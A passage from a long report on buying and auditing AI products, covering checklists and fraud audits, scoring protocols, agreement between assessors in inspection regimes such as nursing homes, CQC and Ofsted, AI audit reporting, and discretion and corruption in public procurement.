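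For a buyer with a few comparable bids and no useful history, a simple total of checked marks is therefore a sensible starting point. The research gives good reason to expect it to beat an unaided overall impression, but not to predict by how much.

### When a checklist makes judgement worse

Experiments with auditors seem to show the opposite. Many audit firms use checklists of red flags, which are warning signs of fraud such as a weak board or bonuses tied to ambitious sales targets. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* summarises a 1989 experiment by Karen Pincus in which some auditors used a red-flag questionnaire and others did not. The questionnaire made no significant difference to how auditors rated the risk of fraud at a company with no fraud. At a company with fraud, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who did not, which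 made the fraudulent company harder to distinguish from the honest one.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from US Securities and Exchange Commission files. Some had a standard risk checklist and others did not. Separately, some had a standard audit programme (a ready-made list of tests) while others designed their own. The checklist users again rated the risk of fraud lower. The auditors with the standard programme planned less effective tests, measured against a benchmark that an expert panel had validated, and were no more willing to call in a fraud specialist.

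Pincus suggested that checklist users may have considered fewer relevant facts, or that the list drew their attention to reassuring signs as well as alarming ones. Wood tested another explanation, that irrelevant details dilute the effect of relevant ones. Such details may also have misled the students who predicted grades from interviews. Wood gave 140 auditors from four large firms a case about a textbook publisher. Half of them ticked yes or no for each of 19 red flags on a checklist. Some versions of the case contained irrelevant facts, such as the company's decision to cut one of its 11 holidays. The auditors then rated the risk of fraud from 0 to 9.

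| Case | Average rating with checklist | Average rating without |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |

The irrelevant facts lowered the checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points and raised the other auditors' ratings by 0.15. Wood concludes that the checklist made dilution worse, although the result is only just significant on a one-sided test.

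The table also supports a more favourable view of checklists. When the high-risk case contained only relevant facts, auditors with a checklist gave it a higher rating than those without, which is the opposite of what Pincus found. The average gap between their ratings for the high-risk and low-risk cases was 1.55 points, against 0.85 for auditors without a checklist. Checklist users were therefore better at telling the two kinds of company apart, as an assessor needs to do, although in a sample of this size the difference could be due to chance.

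These experiments do not contradict the research on formulas, because none of the auditors used one. They filled in a checklist and then formed an overall rating in their heads, which is the step people do badly. Wood suggests calculating the initial rating from the ticked boxes, or passing the checklist to a more experienced manager for the overall judgement. An AI buyer that has officials complete a 40-item form and then write "low", "medium" or "high" at the bottom copies the arrangement that failed in two of the three experiments.

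Later studies suggest that the choice of items on the list also matters. NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors use most are less effective at identifying fraud than some they use less often. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2016), experienced auditors who studied what chief executives had said on conference calls judged fraudulent companies less accurately than honest ones, unless the researchers had first told them that negative emotion is a sign of deception.

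An open question may help too. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when they were prompted to connect the red flags to what the client's managers were trying to achieve. A procurement panel could add a similar prompt to its checklist: "If this vendor wanted to hide poor accuracy, how would it do it?" A chatbot vendor, for example, could leave questions the chatbot declined to answer out of the test score, and the panel could check for that.

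### How liability favours yes-or-no findings

The risk of being sued gives outside auditors another reason to avoid overall judgements. Suppose an auditor reports that a hiring tool is "fair" and it is later found to reject qualified women. A client or investor who relied on the report could argue that the auditor was careless, and a court would have to decide what a competent auditor means by "fair". If the auditor reports only that the vendor tested error rates by sex within the past 12 months, the auditor can produce the dated test as evidence.

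In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, published a report on holding AI developers accountable. It drew on public comments, including one from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI. According to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), ForHumanity argued that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a "binary yes-no inquiry". NTIA noted that an audit may have to weigh several factors instead where there are no agreed standards. In either case, it wanted auditors to disclose what they had examined and how.

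NTIA also listed what it thought an audit should cover. Many of the items require judgement before an auditor can answer yes or no, such as whether training data are of "adequate" quality and whether the developer has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree". If the auditor just ticks yes, the reader cannot see that judgement.

Yes-or-no findings also discard information. If the limit for wrong answers is 20%, products with error rates of 2% and 19% get the same finding. Auditors who worry about lawsuits may prefer to check things that are easy to verify, such as whether a policy exists, and say nothing about whether the product works. A buyer could then receive an accurate report that doesn't help it choose.

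Some auditors want to keep more discretion. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's magazine *Compact*, says that auditors should use their criteria as a starting point and "not as a checklist or a prescription". It acknowledges that this can make audits inconsistent, and recommends using recognised frameworks, publishing the reasons for choosing the criteria and taking advice from several disciplines. An accounting firm has a commercial interest in work that requires professional judgement. When the article appeared, the EU had not yet finished the harmonised standard for auditing a system under its AI Act, so auditors accused of poor judgement would have had little to cite in their defence.

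A buyer that commissions an audit can ask the auditor to answer yes or no on precise items and accept liability for those answers. In a separate section, the auditor can grade less certain matters, such as how well the tests represent real users, and give the evidence and their confidence in it. The contract can cap liability for this section at a lower amount, because an auditor who faces unlimited damages for a frank opinion will probably not give one.

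### Rate first, judge later

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Lovallo and Sibony, presents the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a method they designed for combining separate ratings with an overall judgement. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of the decision, made before anyone discusses the decision as a whole. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that one of the protocol's essential purposes was "basically to delay intuition".

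The idea came from Kahneman's work in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted success poorly, so Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall impressions had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction. Intuition seems to work better after a person has assessed each part of the evidence separately, though this is Kahneman's own account and the article gives no figures.

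A version for buying AI could work like this:

1. Before the tender, the panel chooses a handful of dimensions, such as accuracy, security and support, and decides which are make-or-break. It assesses those first and rejects any bidder that fails one.
2. A different person rates each remaining dimension, using only the evidence on that dimension. Whoever rates security should not know that the demonstration went well.
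3. Each rater gives a number and compares the bidder with known cases. "Better than the chatbot we use now" is clearer than "strong", which could be praise or faint praise depending on who reads it.
4. The panel reviews the ratings one at a time. Members write down their own view before they discuss each rating, and nobody comments on which bidder should win.
5. The chair displays all the ratings together and calculates the total with the published weights.
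6. The panel then discusses the decision as a whole. It accepts the total or overrides it, and gives written reasons for an override.

The total in step 5 and the formal override in step 6 are additions to the method of Kahneman and colleagues. They advise against explicit weights because executives reject them as too mechanical and because criteria may interact in ways that a sum doesn't capture. They would let the panel go straight from the ratings to its own judgement. But the hiring research suggests that it is a mistake to leave the combining to people, and many public buyers have to publish weights anyway. Using the total as the default still delays the panel's judgement until the ratings are complete, and it requires the panel to explain any disagreement with the total.

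There is little direct evidence for the protocol itself. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that adopted it and believed it had made several better investments, but they say the effects will take years to measure. The evidence for the protocol's parts, especially structured interviews, is stronger.

A panel with too many bids to rate in this much detail can use a formula to make a shortlist. Kuncel, Klieger and Ones (*In hiring, algorithms beat instinct*, 2014) recommend that employers do this and then choose among the finalists themselves. If the finalists are close in quality, a poor final choice does less harm than a poor choice from the whole field.

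### One good override and one bad one

Suppose a city wants a three-year contract for a chatbot. It has given four dimensions equal weight, and the raters have finished their work.

| Dimension | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the city's hidden questions | 8 | 7 |
| Security | 7 | 7 |
| Handling of mistakes | 6 | 7 |
| Support | 7 | 5 |
| **Total out of 40** | **28** | **26** |

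A is ahead by two points. Then a panel member learns from a public notice that the maker of the AI model in A's product will withdraw the model in four months. A confirms this and says it will switch to another model, but it has not chosen or tested one. The panel asks B the same question, and B's supplier has committed to supporting its model for the full three years.

An override is justified here. Anyone can check the notice, none of the four ratings took it into account, and it undermines the most important rating, because A earned its 8 for accuracy with a model that residents would use for only a few months. The panel chooses B and records the original total, the notice, both bidders' replies and the name of anyone who disagreed.

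Now suppose there is no such notice, but a panel member has read a news story about A's chatbot giving a resident of another city the wrong deadline for a permit appeal. The story is true and embarrassing, and the member wants to choose B. But A answered 160 of the 200 hidden questions correctly and B answered 140, so the panel already knows that both products make mistakes and that B makes more. One more wrong answer among the 200 would reduce A's result from 80% to 79.5%. The panel should keep A and record why it rejected the override.

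The story would matter more if it revealed a type of failure that the test had missed. For example, if A's chatbot gave wrong deadlines only in Spanish and all 200 questions were in English, the panel should test both products in Spanish and correct the accuracy ratings if necessary. The corrected ratings might change the winner without any override.

The city also has to prepare for overrides before it publishes the tender. Under European and British rules, a panel cannot reject the winning bid for a reason unrelated to the published criteria. The tender documents could, for example, allow the city to reject a bid if verified evidence shows that the tested product will not be available for the whole contract. American federal agencies have more freedom to depart from the ratings, but they must still base their decisions on the stated factors.

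A year later, the city can count its overrides and check whether the stated reasons held up, for instance whether the supplier withdrew the model on the date it gave. It can't work out how often the overrides were right, because it can't tell how the losing bidders would have performed. If the panel overrides a third of the totals, either the formula is missing something important or the panel is treating too many cases as exceptions. If the same good reason comes up twice, it belongs in the next tender as a pass/fail requirement.

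## Getting two assessors to the same answer

In the chatbot example, Bidder A led Bidder B by 28 points to 26, and each score came from a single rater. If a different official had scored Bidder A's support at 5 instead of 7, the bidders would have tied. A city needs to know how much the scores depend on who gave them before it treats a two-point lead as meaningful.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two assessors score the same way, but it can mislead when nearly everything passes. Suppose two assessors check the same 100 items on a vendor's form, and each fails five items that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the items, but they don't agree on a single failure.

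| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor passes** | 85 | 6 |
| **First assessor fails** | 6 | 3 |

The two assessors agree on 88 of the 100 items, only about four more than we would expect by chance. Each assessor passed 91 items. If they each passed 91% of items at random, they would both pass 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of the items and both fail 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8%, so they would agree on 83.6%.

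Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that the assessors could have achieved above chance:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the assessors had both passed 44 items, both failed 44 and disagreed on the other 12, with each passing six of them, they would still have agreed on 88%, but chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa would have been 0.76. Kappa therefore depends on how common failures are, so comparing it between forms with very different pass rates is risky.

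Kappa is low in the first case because the two assessors mostly failed different items. Each failed nine, but only three were the same. Their totals would hide this, because both would be 91 out of 100. Agreement on totals may be enough for ranking bidders, but it is not enough if a single failed item disqualifies a bidder or becomes something the vendor has to fix.

### Thirty-one standards against hundreds

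More precise rules may not make assessors agree more, though people who want agreement usually ask for them. The best-known evidence comes from nursing homes. After a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987, including that staff should respect residents' dignity and that the home should feel homelike. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, recall being embarrassed when they described these standards to American regulators, and expected them to be unreliable.

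The test used a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors visited each home as usual, for an average of 6.5 hours. An experienced nurse inspected it at the same time, and the nurse and the team were not allowed to discuss the standards. Each side then rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The two sides compared ratings, argued about the differences and could change their ratings. They could change them again after the home had responded to the team's findings.

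The reliability coefficient for total scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for the blind ratings and 0.96 after the two sides had conferred, and it did not change after the home responded. Agreement on individual standards was also high. For example, the two sides gave the same rating for whether a home was homelike in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% afterwards.

A high pass rate does not seem to explain these results. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes were rated "met", and the two sides were as likely to agree on the worse ratings as on "met". The nurses had also tended to choose homes with problems, to create more opportunities for disagreement.

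American inspectors had far more rules and generally larger teams. Three studies sent two teams to the same homes.

| Study | Homes | Time between visits | Overlap in problems cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of all citations |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of the first team's citations |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of all citations |

Some of the disagreement probably came from changes between visits, since the overlap was highest when both teams were there together. But the changes a home makes after an inspection are normally fixes, so they are unlikely to explain why the second team in Tennessee found twice as many problems as the first.

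The American and Australian figures also measure different things. Suppose two inspectors apply 500 rules and each cites 20 violations, five of them the same. Only a quarter of each inspector's citations match, yet they agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%. Comparing 25% with 0.93 therefore exaggerates the gap. The disagreement is still real, because kappa in this example is only 0.22.

The Wisconsin researchers also designed their own measure of care, which had just 11 criteria and allows a fairer comparison. Pairs of professionals who used it in nine homes reached a reliability of 0.78, so American assessors could evidently agree when they had a short list. In another 65 homes, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of violations that government inspectors had cited.

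### Why the longer list did worse

By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards for American nursing homes, and, with state rules added, most inspectors had over a thousand to check. Braithwaite and Braithwaite observed 44 American inspections and 59 Australian ones, and found that the American teams could not get through the list. They typically agreed on what was wrong with a home and then looked for a rule to cite. The team leader ticked "met" for the remaining rules without reading them. One inspector estimated that they used 10% of the state's rules repeatedly and most of them never.

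Inspectors therefore checked different items depending on their training and habits, with nurses finding nursing problems and pharmacists finding drug problems. One team rated every dietary standard as "met" because the food problems looked so serious that it wanted to leave them for a dietician to assess two weeks later.

The long list gave inspectors more discretion, though it was meant to give them less. They could cite a problem under one minor rule if they thought a home was trying hard, or cite it under two and trigger a serious penalty if they did not.

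An Australian team could work through all 31 standards. After the visit, its members listed the good and bad evidence on each one and gathered more if they did not have enough. They then had to explain every rating to the home's managers. The researchers think this discussion produced the agreement, and that the discussion was possible only because the list was short.

If an AI vendor's form has 200 items, and two officials each have time to verify 40 chosen independently at random, they will have only about eight in common. If the form has 12 broad questions instead, both officials can look for evidence on all of them.

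Precise rules also made gaming easier. When inspectors counted attendance at activities, homes wheeled in sleeping residents. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) calls this ritualism, following approved procedures while losing sight of the goal. One American home that had to add goals to its care plans wrote that a resident would "smoke in room only 3 days a week".

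Once homes have learned to produce the right paperwork, an inspector who also checks the care itself will disagree with one who checks only the paperwork. In a New York trial, inspectors were instructed to assess a pressure sore by reviewing the patient's chart. One inspector also watched staff treat the sore and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this as an error because the inspector had done more than the instructions required. The inspector's finding was more valid, but it lowered the measured reliability.

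Broad standards work better if assessors agree on whose opinion counts. An Australian nursing-home chain complained that inspectors had passed the food in one home and failed identical food in another. The two decisions could both have been right, because the standard depended on whether residents liked the food. Inspectors with different tastes can still agree on what the residents told them. An AI buyer could similarly replace "Is the interface easy to use?" with "Did the permit staff who tried it manage to finish their work?"

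### How far the nursing-home result goes

Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their conclusion about the two countries may be wrong, because all the studies were small and had design flaws. Their own study compared each team with a single nurse, not with another team. They expected this to reduce agreement, since one person misses more than a team, and the nurses admitted missing something important more often than the teams did. But only two nurses did all the independent ratings, so the study shows how well teams agreed with two experienced people, not how well any two inspectors would agree.

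It also measured agreement only within each state, so it could not detect whether inspectors in Sydney and Melbourne applied different standards. The researchers' fieldwork suggested that such differences were a serious problem.

Training is another possible explanation. About 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and when 410 of them rated their own homes, their total scores correlated at 0.88 with the inspectors' scores. The directors gave higher marks than the inspectors did, a difference that correlation doesn't measure. Still, both groups seem to have understood the wording of the standards, and nobody tested whether 31 broad standards would work as well for people unfamiliar with them. No study changed the number of standards while keeping everything else the same.

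The Australian inspectors may also have agreed partly because none of them looked very hard. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that Australian inspectors consistently missed on their initial visits.

Australia later replaced the 1987 system, and in 2021 a royal commission on aged care reported widespread substandard care and weak regulation. Its findings concerned the later system, so they do not refute the 1995 study, but they show that a country whose inspectors once agreed closely could still fail to protect residents.

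### Food inspectors in pairs

Conferring was only one feature of the Australian system, but a later American experiment tested it separately. For *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) worked with the health department of King County, Washington. Half of the food inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting with a randomly selected colleague. They took turns leading inspections, and each recorded violations independently. The other half worked alone as usual.

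The paired inspectors disagreed about 60% of the time when looking at the same kitchen. In one restaurant, two inspectors disagreed over whether a Caesar dressing made with raw eggs was a violation. The model food code runs to nearly 800 pages, and Ho reports that inspectors differed over both what the code meant and how serious a risk was. The department used these disagreements to choose topics for weekly meetings, where inspectors discussed photographs from the field and wrote guidance on the most confusing items.

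Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. King County made peer review a permanent practice.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause and effect than the nursing-home comparison. The inspectors kept their long code, so a department can improve consistency without rewriting its rules. But the pairing, the meetings and the new guidance were introduced together, so Ho cannot say how much each contributed. More citations also don't necessarily mean safer food, because lenient inspectors may have started to notice real hazards or may have learned to write up trivial ones.

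Pairing assessors would add considerable but manageable work for an AI buyer. A panel that assesses three tenders a year could pair its members on one of them and use their disagreements to revise the scoring guide for the other two.

### England's care regulator gives up scoring

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and care services in England, tried to make its judgements more consistent by using numerical scores. It had long rated services by asking whether they were safe, effective, caring, responsive and well-led. Under a new framework introduced in late 2023, inspectors assessed up to 34 "quality statements" under these five questions. For each statement, they gave a score from 1 to 4 to each of up to six categories of evidence, such as observation and feedback from staff. A full assessment could therefore involve 204 scores, which a formula combined into ratings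 from "inadequate" to "outstanding".

Mike Richards, CQC's former chief inspector of hospitals, reviewed the framework and found virtually no support among staff for scoring each category of evidence (CQC, 2024). One person called the scoring a "pseudoscience", and staff saw a risk that people would adjust scores to get the rating they wanted. The categories also carried equal weight even where one was plainly more informative. For example, patients can report a good experience of a surgeon whose treatment is harming them.

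The list of 34 statements was too long to use in full. Inspectors of adult social care initially assessed only five of them, later 10 to 12, and sometimes combined the new scores with ratings from several years earlier. At least 96 social care services, about 10% of those assessed, were rated "good" while breaking a regulation. Under the previous method, a service in breach of a fundamental standard could not be rated "good".

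Richards relied mainly on conversations with CQC staff and did not measure whether two inspectors would give the same score. As a former chief inspector, he had helped to run the earlier system that many of those staff wanted back. In one comparison, about 150 family doctors' practices assessed under the new method had very different ratings from about 150 assessed under the old one, but the two groups may have differed in quality. Some of the frustration was with a computer system that made uploading evidence very slow. The review is good evidence that this scoring system failed, but weaker evidence against scoring in general.

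CQC stopped scoring the categories of evidence in December 2024, according to its record of changes to its guidance. It then consulted on abolishing the remaining scores, and about 80% of respondents supported its proposed changes to how it assesses and rates services. In March 2026, CQC's *Our initial response to our public consultation* confirmed that inspectors would rate each of the five questions directly, using professional judgement. They would be guided by written descriptions of each rating, with separate versions for hospitals, social care and other sectors. CQC also promised more training and quality checks, because respondents worried that judgements would vary.

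The new system was not yet in general use in the summer of 2026. Family Action, a charity, told its staff in July that CQC would run pilots until October alongside the existing framework. In August, CQC's *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* described continuing tests and plans for more consultation in the autumn. A survey of hospital leaders summarised in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Rebuilding trust in the CQC* (2026) found that many of the problems of 2024 remained, although some leaders said reports were faster and better. It is too early to know whether written descriptions will produce more agreement than the scores did.

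### From one school grade to several

England's schools inspectorate, Ofsted, had the opposite problem when it gave each state school a single overall grade, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". In December 2023 a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to the suicide of Ruth Perry, a head teacher whose school Ofsted had downgraded. In January 2024 a parliamentary committee called for an alternative to one-word grades, and the government scrapped them that September. The debate was mostly about the harm the grades caused and how little they told parents, and less about whether two inspectors would agree on them.

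Ofsted has replaced its single grade with report cards that grade each area separately, such as leadership or inclusion. CQC is moving from many small scores to a few graded questions, so both are heading towards a handful of ratings with a description of each level.

The first year's results show why grades alone cannot measure reliability. Greensheets' *‘Enough is enough’ says Oliver, as Ofsted annual report published* (2026) reports that inspectors gave 51% of London schools one of the top two grades for leadership and governance, against 20% in the rest of England. London's schools may be much better led, or their inspectors may be more generous. To find out, Ofsted could send inspectors from other regions to grade some London schools independently. The comparison between the Australian states lacked this test.

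*What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 inspections and found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades. Those schools could be weaker, or inspectors could be making too little allowance for the schools' harder job.

Separate grades have also been less informative than ministers hoped. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) reports that only 5% of schools received grades showing both strengths and weaknesses. Good schools may tend to be good at everything, but inspectors may also let an overall impression influence every grade, in which case five ratings contain little more information than one.

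Ofsted's chief inspector, Martyn Oliver, said in November that some further reforms could happen "really quickly" and others would probably wait until next September (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver*).

### Do AI auditors agree?

There is little direct evidence on whether two AI auditors would reach the same verdict on the same system. In the closest case so far, New York's review of its law on hiring tools, state officials found far more problems than city officials had in the same companies' audits. But the city had not used its own workbook, so the gap may be due more to effort than to how hard the audits were to interpret.

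The researchers who scored the FactSheets disagreed most about where partial disclosure ended and substantive disclosure began, so a scoring guide should describe that boundary with particular care.

Reports on advanced AI systems often leave out information a reader needs to compare two auditors. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored nine aspects of 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 0.86. The lowest scores were for how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15) and what access and resources they had (0.35).

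Three of the reports covered the same OpenAI model, o1. The evaluation group METR's report averaged 0.78, OpenAI's own 0.89 and the UK AI Safety Institute's 1.25. Reports from a single company varied even more, with four from Google DeepMind ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. These scores measure only completeness, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The scores suggest that a reader would struggle to find out why the three organisations disagreed about o1 if they had, but they don't show that the organisations did disagree.

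### What another team needs to repeat an audit

Staufer and colleagues propose a standard "audit card" to fill these gaps. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canadian officials for an international network of government AI evaluators, makes similar recommendations with more technical detail. An audit report on the city's permit chatbot that followed both would include the following.

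| Subject | What the auditor should record |
|---|---|
| Product | Version, settings and the standing instructions given to the model |
| Questions | Number, source, date and languages |
| Marking | The scoring guide and how it treats declined questions; if an AI model did the marking, its version and instructions, and how many marks people checked |
| Access | Whether the auditor saw internal logs or only used the finished product, and how much time and money it had |
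| Uncertainty | The range of results that another set of similar questions might give |
| Auditor | Relevant expertise, who chose and paid the auditor, and who reviewed the work |
| Expiry | Changes that would make the result out of date, such as a new underlying model |

The entry on uncertainty helps keep assessors from mistaking chance differences for disagreement. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If another team gets 87 with different questions, the two results may still be consistent. Two teams that each put 100 random questions to a chatbot with a true accuracy of 85% will get results at least four points apart about half the time.

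An auditor cannot always publish everything. Developers may train on published test questions, and instructions for defeating a model's safeguards could help criminals. ISED suggests publishing a general description and sharing sensitive details with trusted bodies, such as other government evaluators. For a city, this could mean giving the hidden permit questions to a second auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

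The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published a reporting template, and ISED expects such templates to become more common. Templates make omissions easier to spot, but ISED warns that an overly rigid one could encourage gaming. Repeating an audit exactly tests only whether the first team followed its method correctly. If the first team asked every question in English, a second team that reuses those questions will miss the same failures in Spanish. An independent team should therefore repeat part of the original test and design part of its own.

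### Steps for a panel

A panel can start by writing anchors, which describe the evidence that earns each mark, like those for the bias testing item. Before the tender opens, every member should use them to score two or three old or invented bids. If one member gives a bid 3 and another gives it 5, the panel can clarify the anchor before it affects a real bidder.

Members should then rate the real bids without seeing each other's marks, and note the evidence behind each rating. Averaging these first ratings removes some individual quirks. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.6, the average of two similar raters has a reliability of 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75, and the average of three has 0.82. This works only if the raters' errors are independent, which they won't be if everyone has heard the chair's opinion.

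When the panel meets, it should find out why members disagreed. In the nursing-home study, about half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had different information, and half because they interpreted a standard differently. If one member missed a test log, showing it to them resolves the disagreement. If members read the log differently, the panel needs to agree on what the anchor means and apply that reading to every bidder. Nobody should have to change a mark just to reach agreement. The panel should also calculate its reliability from the blind ratings, since agreement after a discussion may just mean that junior members gave in.

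A buyer that cannot have two raters mark every answer can have a second rater mark a sample. Suppose one official marks 150 answers and a colleague re-marks 30 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the original marks. If they agree on 27, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%, so a sample this size can reveal serious disagreement but is too small to show that disagreement is rare. The colleague should also re-mark every answer that could disqualify a bidder.

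Finally, the panel can publish its disagreements along with its scores. If three raters give Bidder A 8, 7 and 3 for security and give Bidder B 6, 6 and 6, both average 6, but the third rater saw something in A's bid that worried them. The published record should include that rater's reason and whether the panel resolved the disagreement.

Officials may be reluctant to do this. Braithwaite and Braithwaite found almost no reliability studies of any inspectorate, and one reason was that agencies feared defence lawyers would use the results against them. A losing bidder's lawyer could do the same with a panel's first ratings. The city can limit that risk by deciding in advance how disagreement between assessors will affect the result. For example, it could state in its tender documents that it will treat a lead of less than two points as a tie and choose the cheaper bid.

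## Limiting favouritism and capture

If every member of a panel hopes to work for Bidder A, their marks for it may agree closely and all be too high. Fixing the questions and weights in advance limits this by reducing officials' discretion. It makes it harder to help a friend, but it also stops an honest official from acting on what they know. Economists have measured both effects, mostly in pollution control and public works.

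### Choosing whom to inspect

The Pollution Control Board in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, is responsible for about 20,000 plants. It cannot visit them as often as the rules require, so its staff choose which ones to visit. They could use that discretion to find the worst polluters or to avoid inspecting certain owners' plants.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to test what happens when staff lose some of this choice. According to J-PAL's project summary of the same name, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 high-polluting plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each of the 481 got one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter. The Board's staff had no say in where the extra visits went.

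Inspections roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the Board chose. Left to its own judgement, the Board inspected half the plants less than once a year and visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices and estimated that the Board's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would.

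The threefold figure comes from a simulation based on the assumption that the Board picks plants to reduce pollution, so it cannot show whether some officials took bribes to stay away from particular plants. But the researchers observed the difference in extreme violators directly, and it suggests that staff mostly used their discretion well. They had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

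An AI regulator faces the same choice. Suppose it can examine 30 of the 400 employers that use hiring software, and 40 of the 400 have a serious problem. If it picks 30 at random, it will find three with a serious problem on average. If it uses complaints and vendor records to identify a group in which a third of employers have a serious problem, and picks 30 from that group, it will find ten on average.

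*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of what AI auditing could learn from other fields, cites research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their performance at later inspections. It also cites evidence that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as bad roads. Job applicants may not complain either, because they rarely know that software rejected them.

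The regulator could therefore choose 24 of its 30 employers by judgement and draw the other six at random. If inspectors on the random visits keep finding serious problems at employers that looked safe, either the regulator's information is poor or somebody is protecting those employers. Random visits also prevent employers from relying on a friendly official to keep them off the list.

### Choosing whom to invite

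Procurement officials can offer more valuable favours than inspectors can, because they decide who gets the money. Studies from three countries have conflicting findings on whether discretion improves or worsens procurement.

In Italy in the early 2000s, buyers of public works worth less than €300,000 could fairly easily hold a restricted auction, in which they chose whom to invite. Above that threshold, they almost always had to let any certified firm bid. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared projects on either side of the threshold, which should otherwise be similar. In a VoxEU article on their later results, they report that discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly from the same buyer, but had no clear effect on the number of bidders, the discount on price or cost overruns. Repeat winners also tended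 to finish their work faster.

Repeat wins can come from favouritism, and some probably do, but they can also come from an official remembering who did a good job. The Italian results fit the second explanation better, at least on average.

Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, had more direct evidence on corruption. They matched over 200,000 Italian auctions from 2000 to 2016 to a confidential list of people whom the domestic security agency suspected of crimes. Firms with a suspected owner or senior employee won 17% of the contracts. The people on the list had been investigated, not necessarily convicted, but few researchers have data as good.

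When officials invited as many bidders as the law required, firms under investigation were no more likely to win than when anyone could bid. When officials invited too few, these firms were 1.9 percentage points more likely to win, an increase of 11%. Officials under suspicion were 2.9 percentage points more likely to use the auction types associated with corruption.

One of those types was the scored auction, which gives marks for other qualities as well as price. Scored auctions were one percentage point more likely than lowest-price auctions to go to a firm under investigation. An official can write the criteria or award the marks to favour a particular firm. The difference is small, and it is a correlation. Scored auctions also had lower cost overruns, so the finding doesn't show that Italy would be better off buying everything on price.

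Italy later gave officials much more freedom, raising the limit for negotiated contracts from €300,000 to €1 million by 2011. The share of auctions that used negotiation rose from 10% in 2006 to 60% in 2012, and officials invited enough bidders in 83% of the negotiated auctions. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the change increased the number of winners under investigation by only 0.05%, while discretion reduced delays by 14%.

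From 2011, Hungarian public agencies could skip the open auction for goods and services with an expected value below 25 million forints (about $90,000) and invite at least three firms instead. The agencies set the expected value themselves. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) found that a large spike of contracts just under the limit appeared after the reform.

The spike makes a simple comparison across the line misleading, because agencies that wanted to avoid an auction had moved their contracts below it. Winning firms just below the line were about 32% less productive than those just above. After correcting for the agencies' behaviour, Szucs estimated that discretion itself reduced the winner's productivity by 10% to 12% and raised prices by 6% to 8%. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also concludes that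 discretion raised prices and benefited firms with connections to the governing party.

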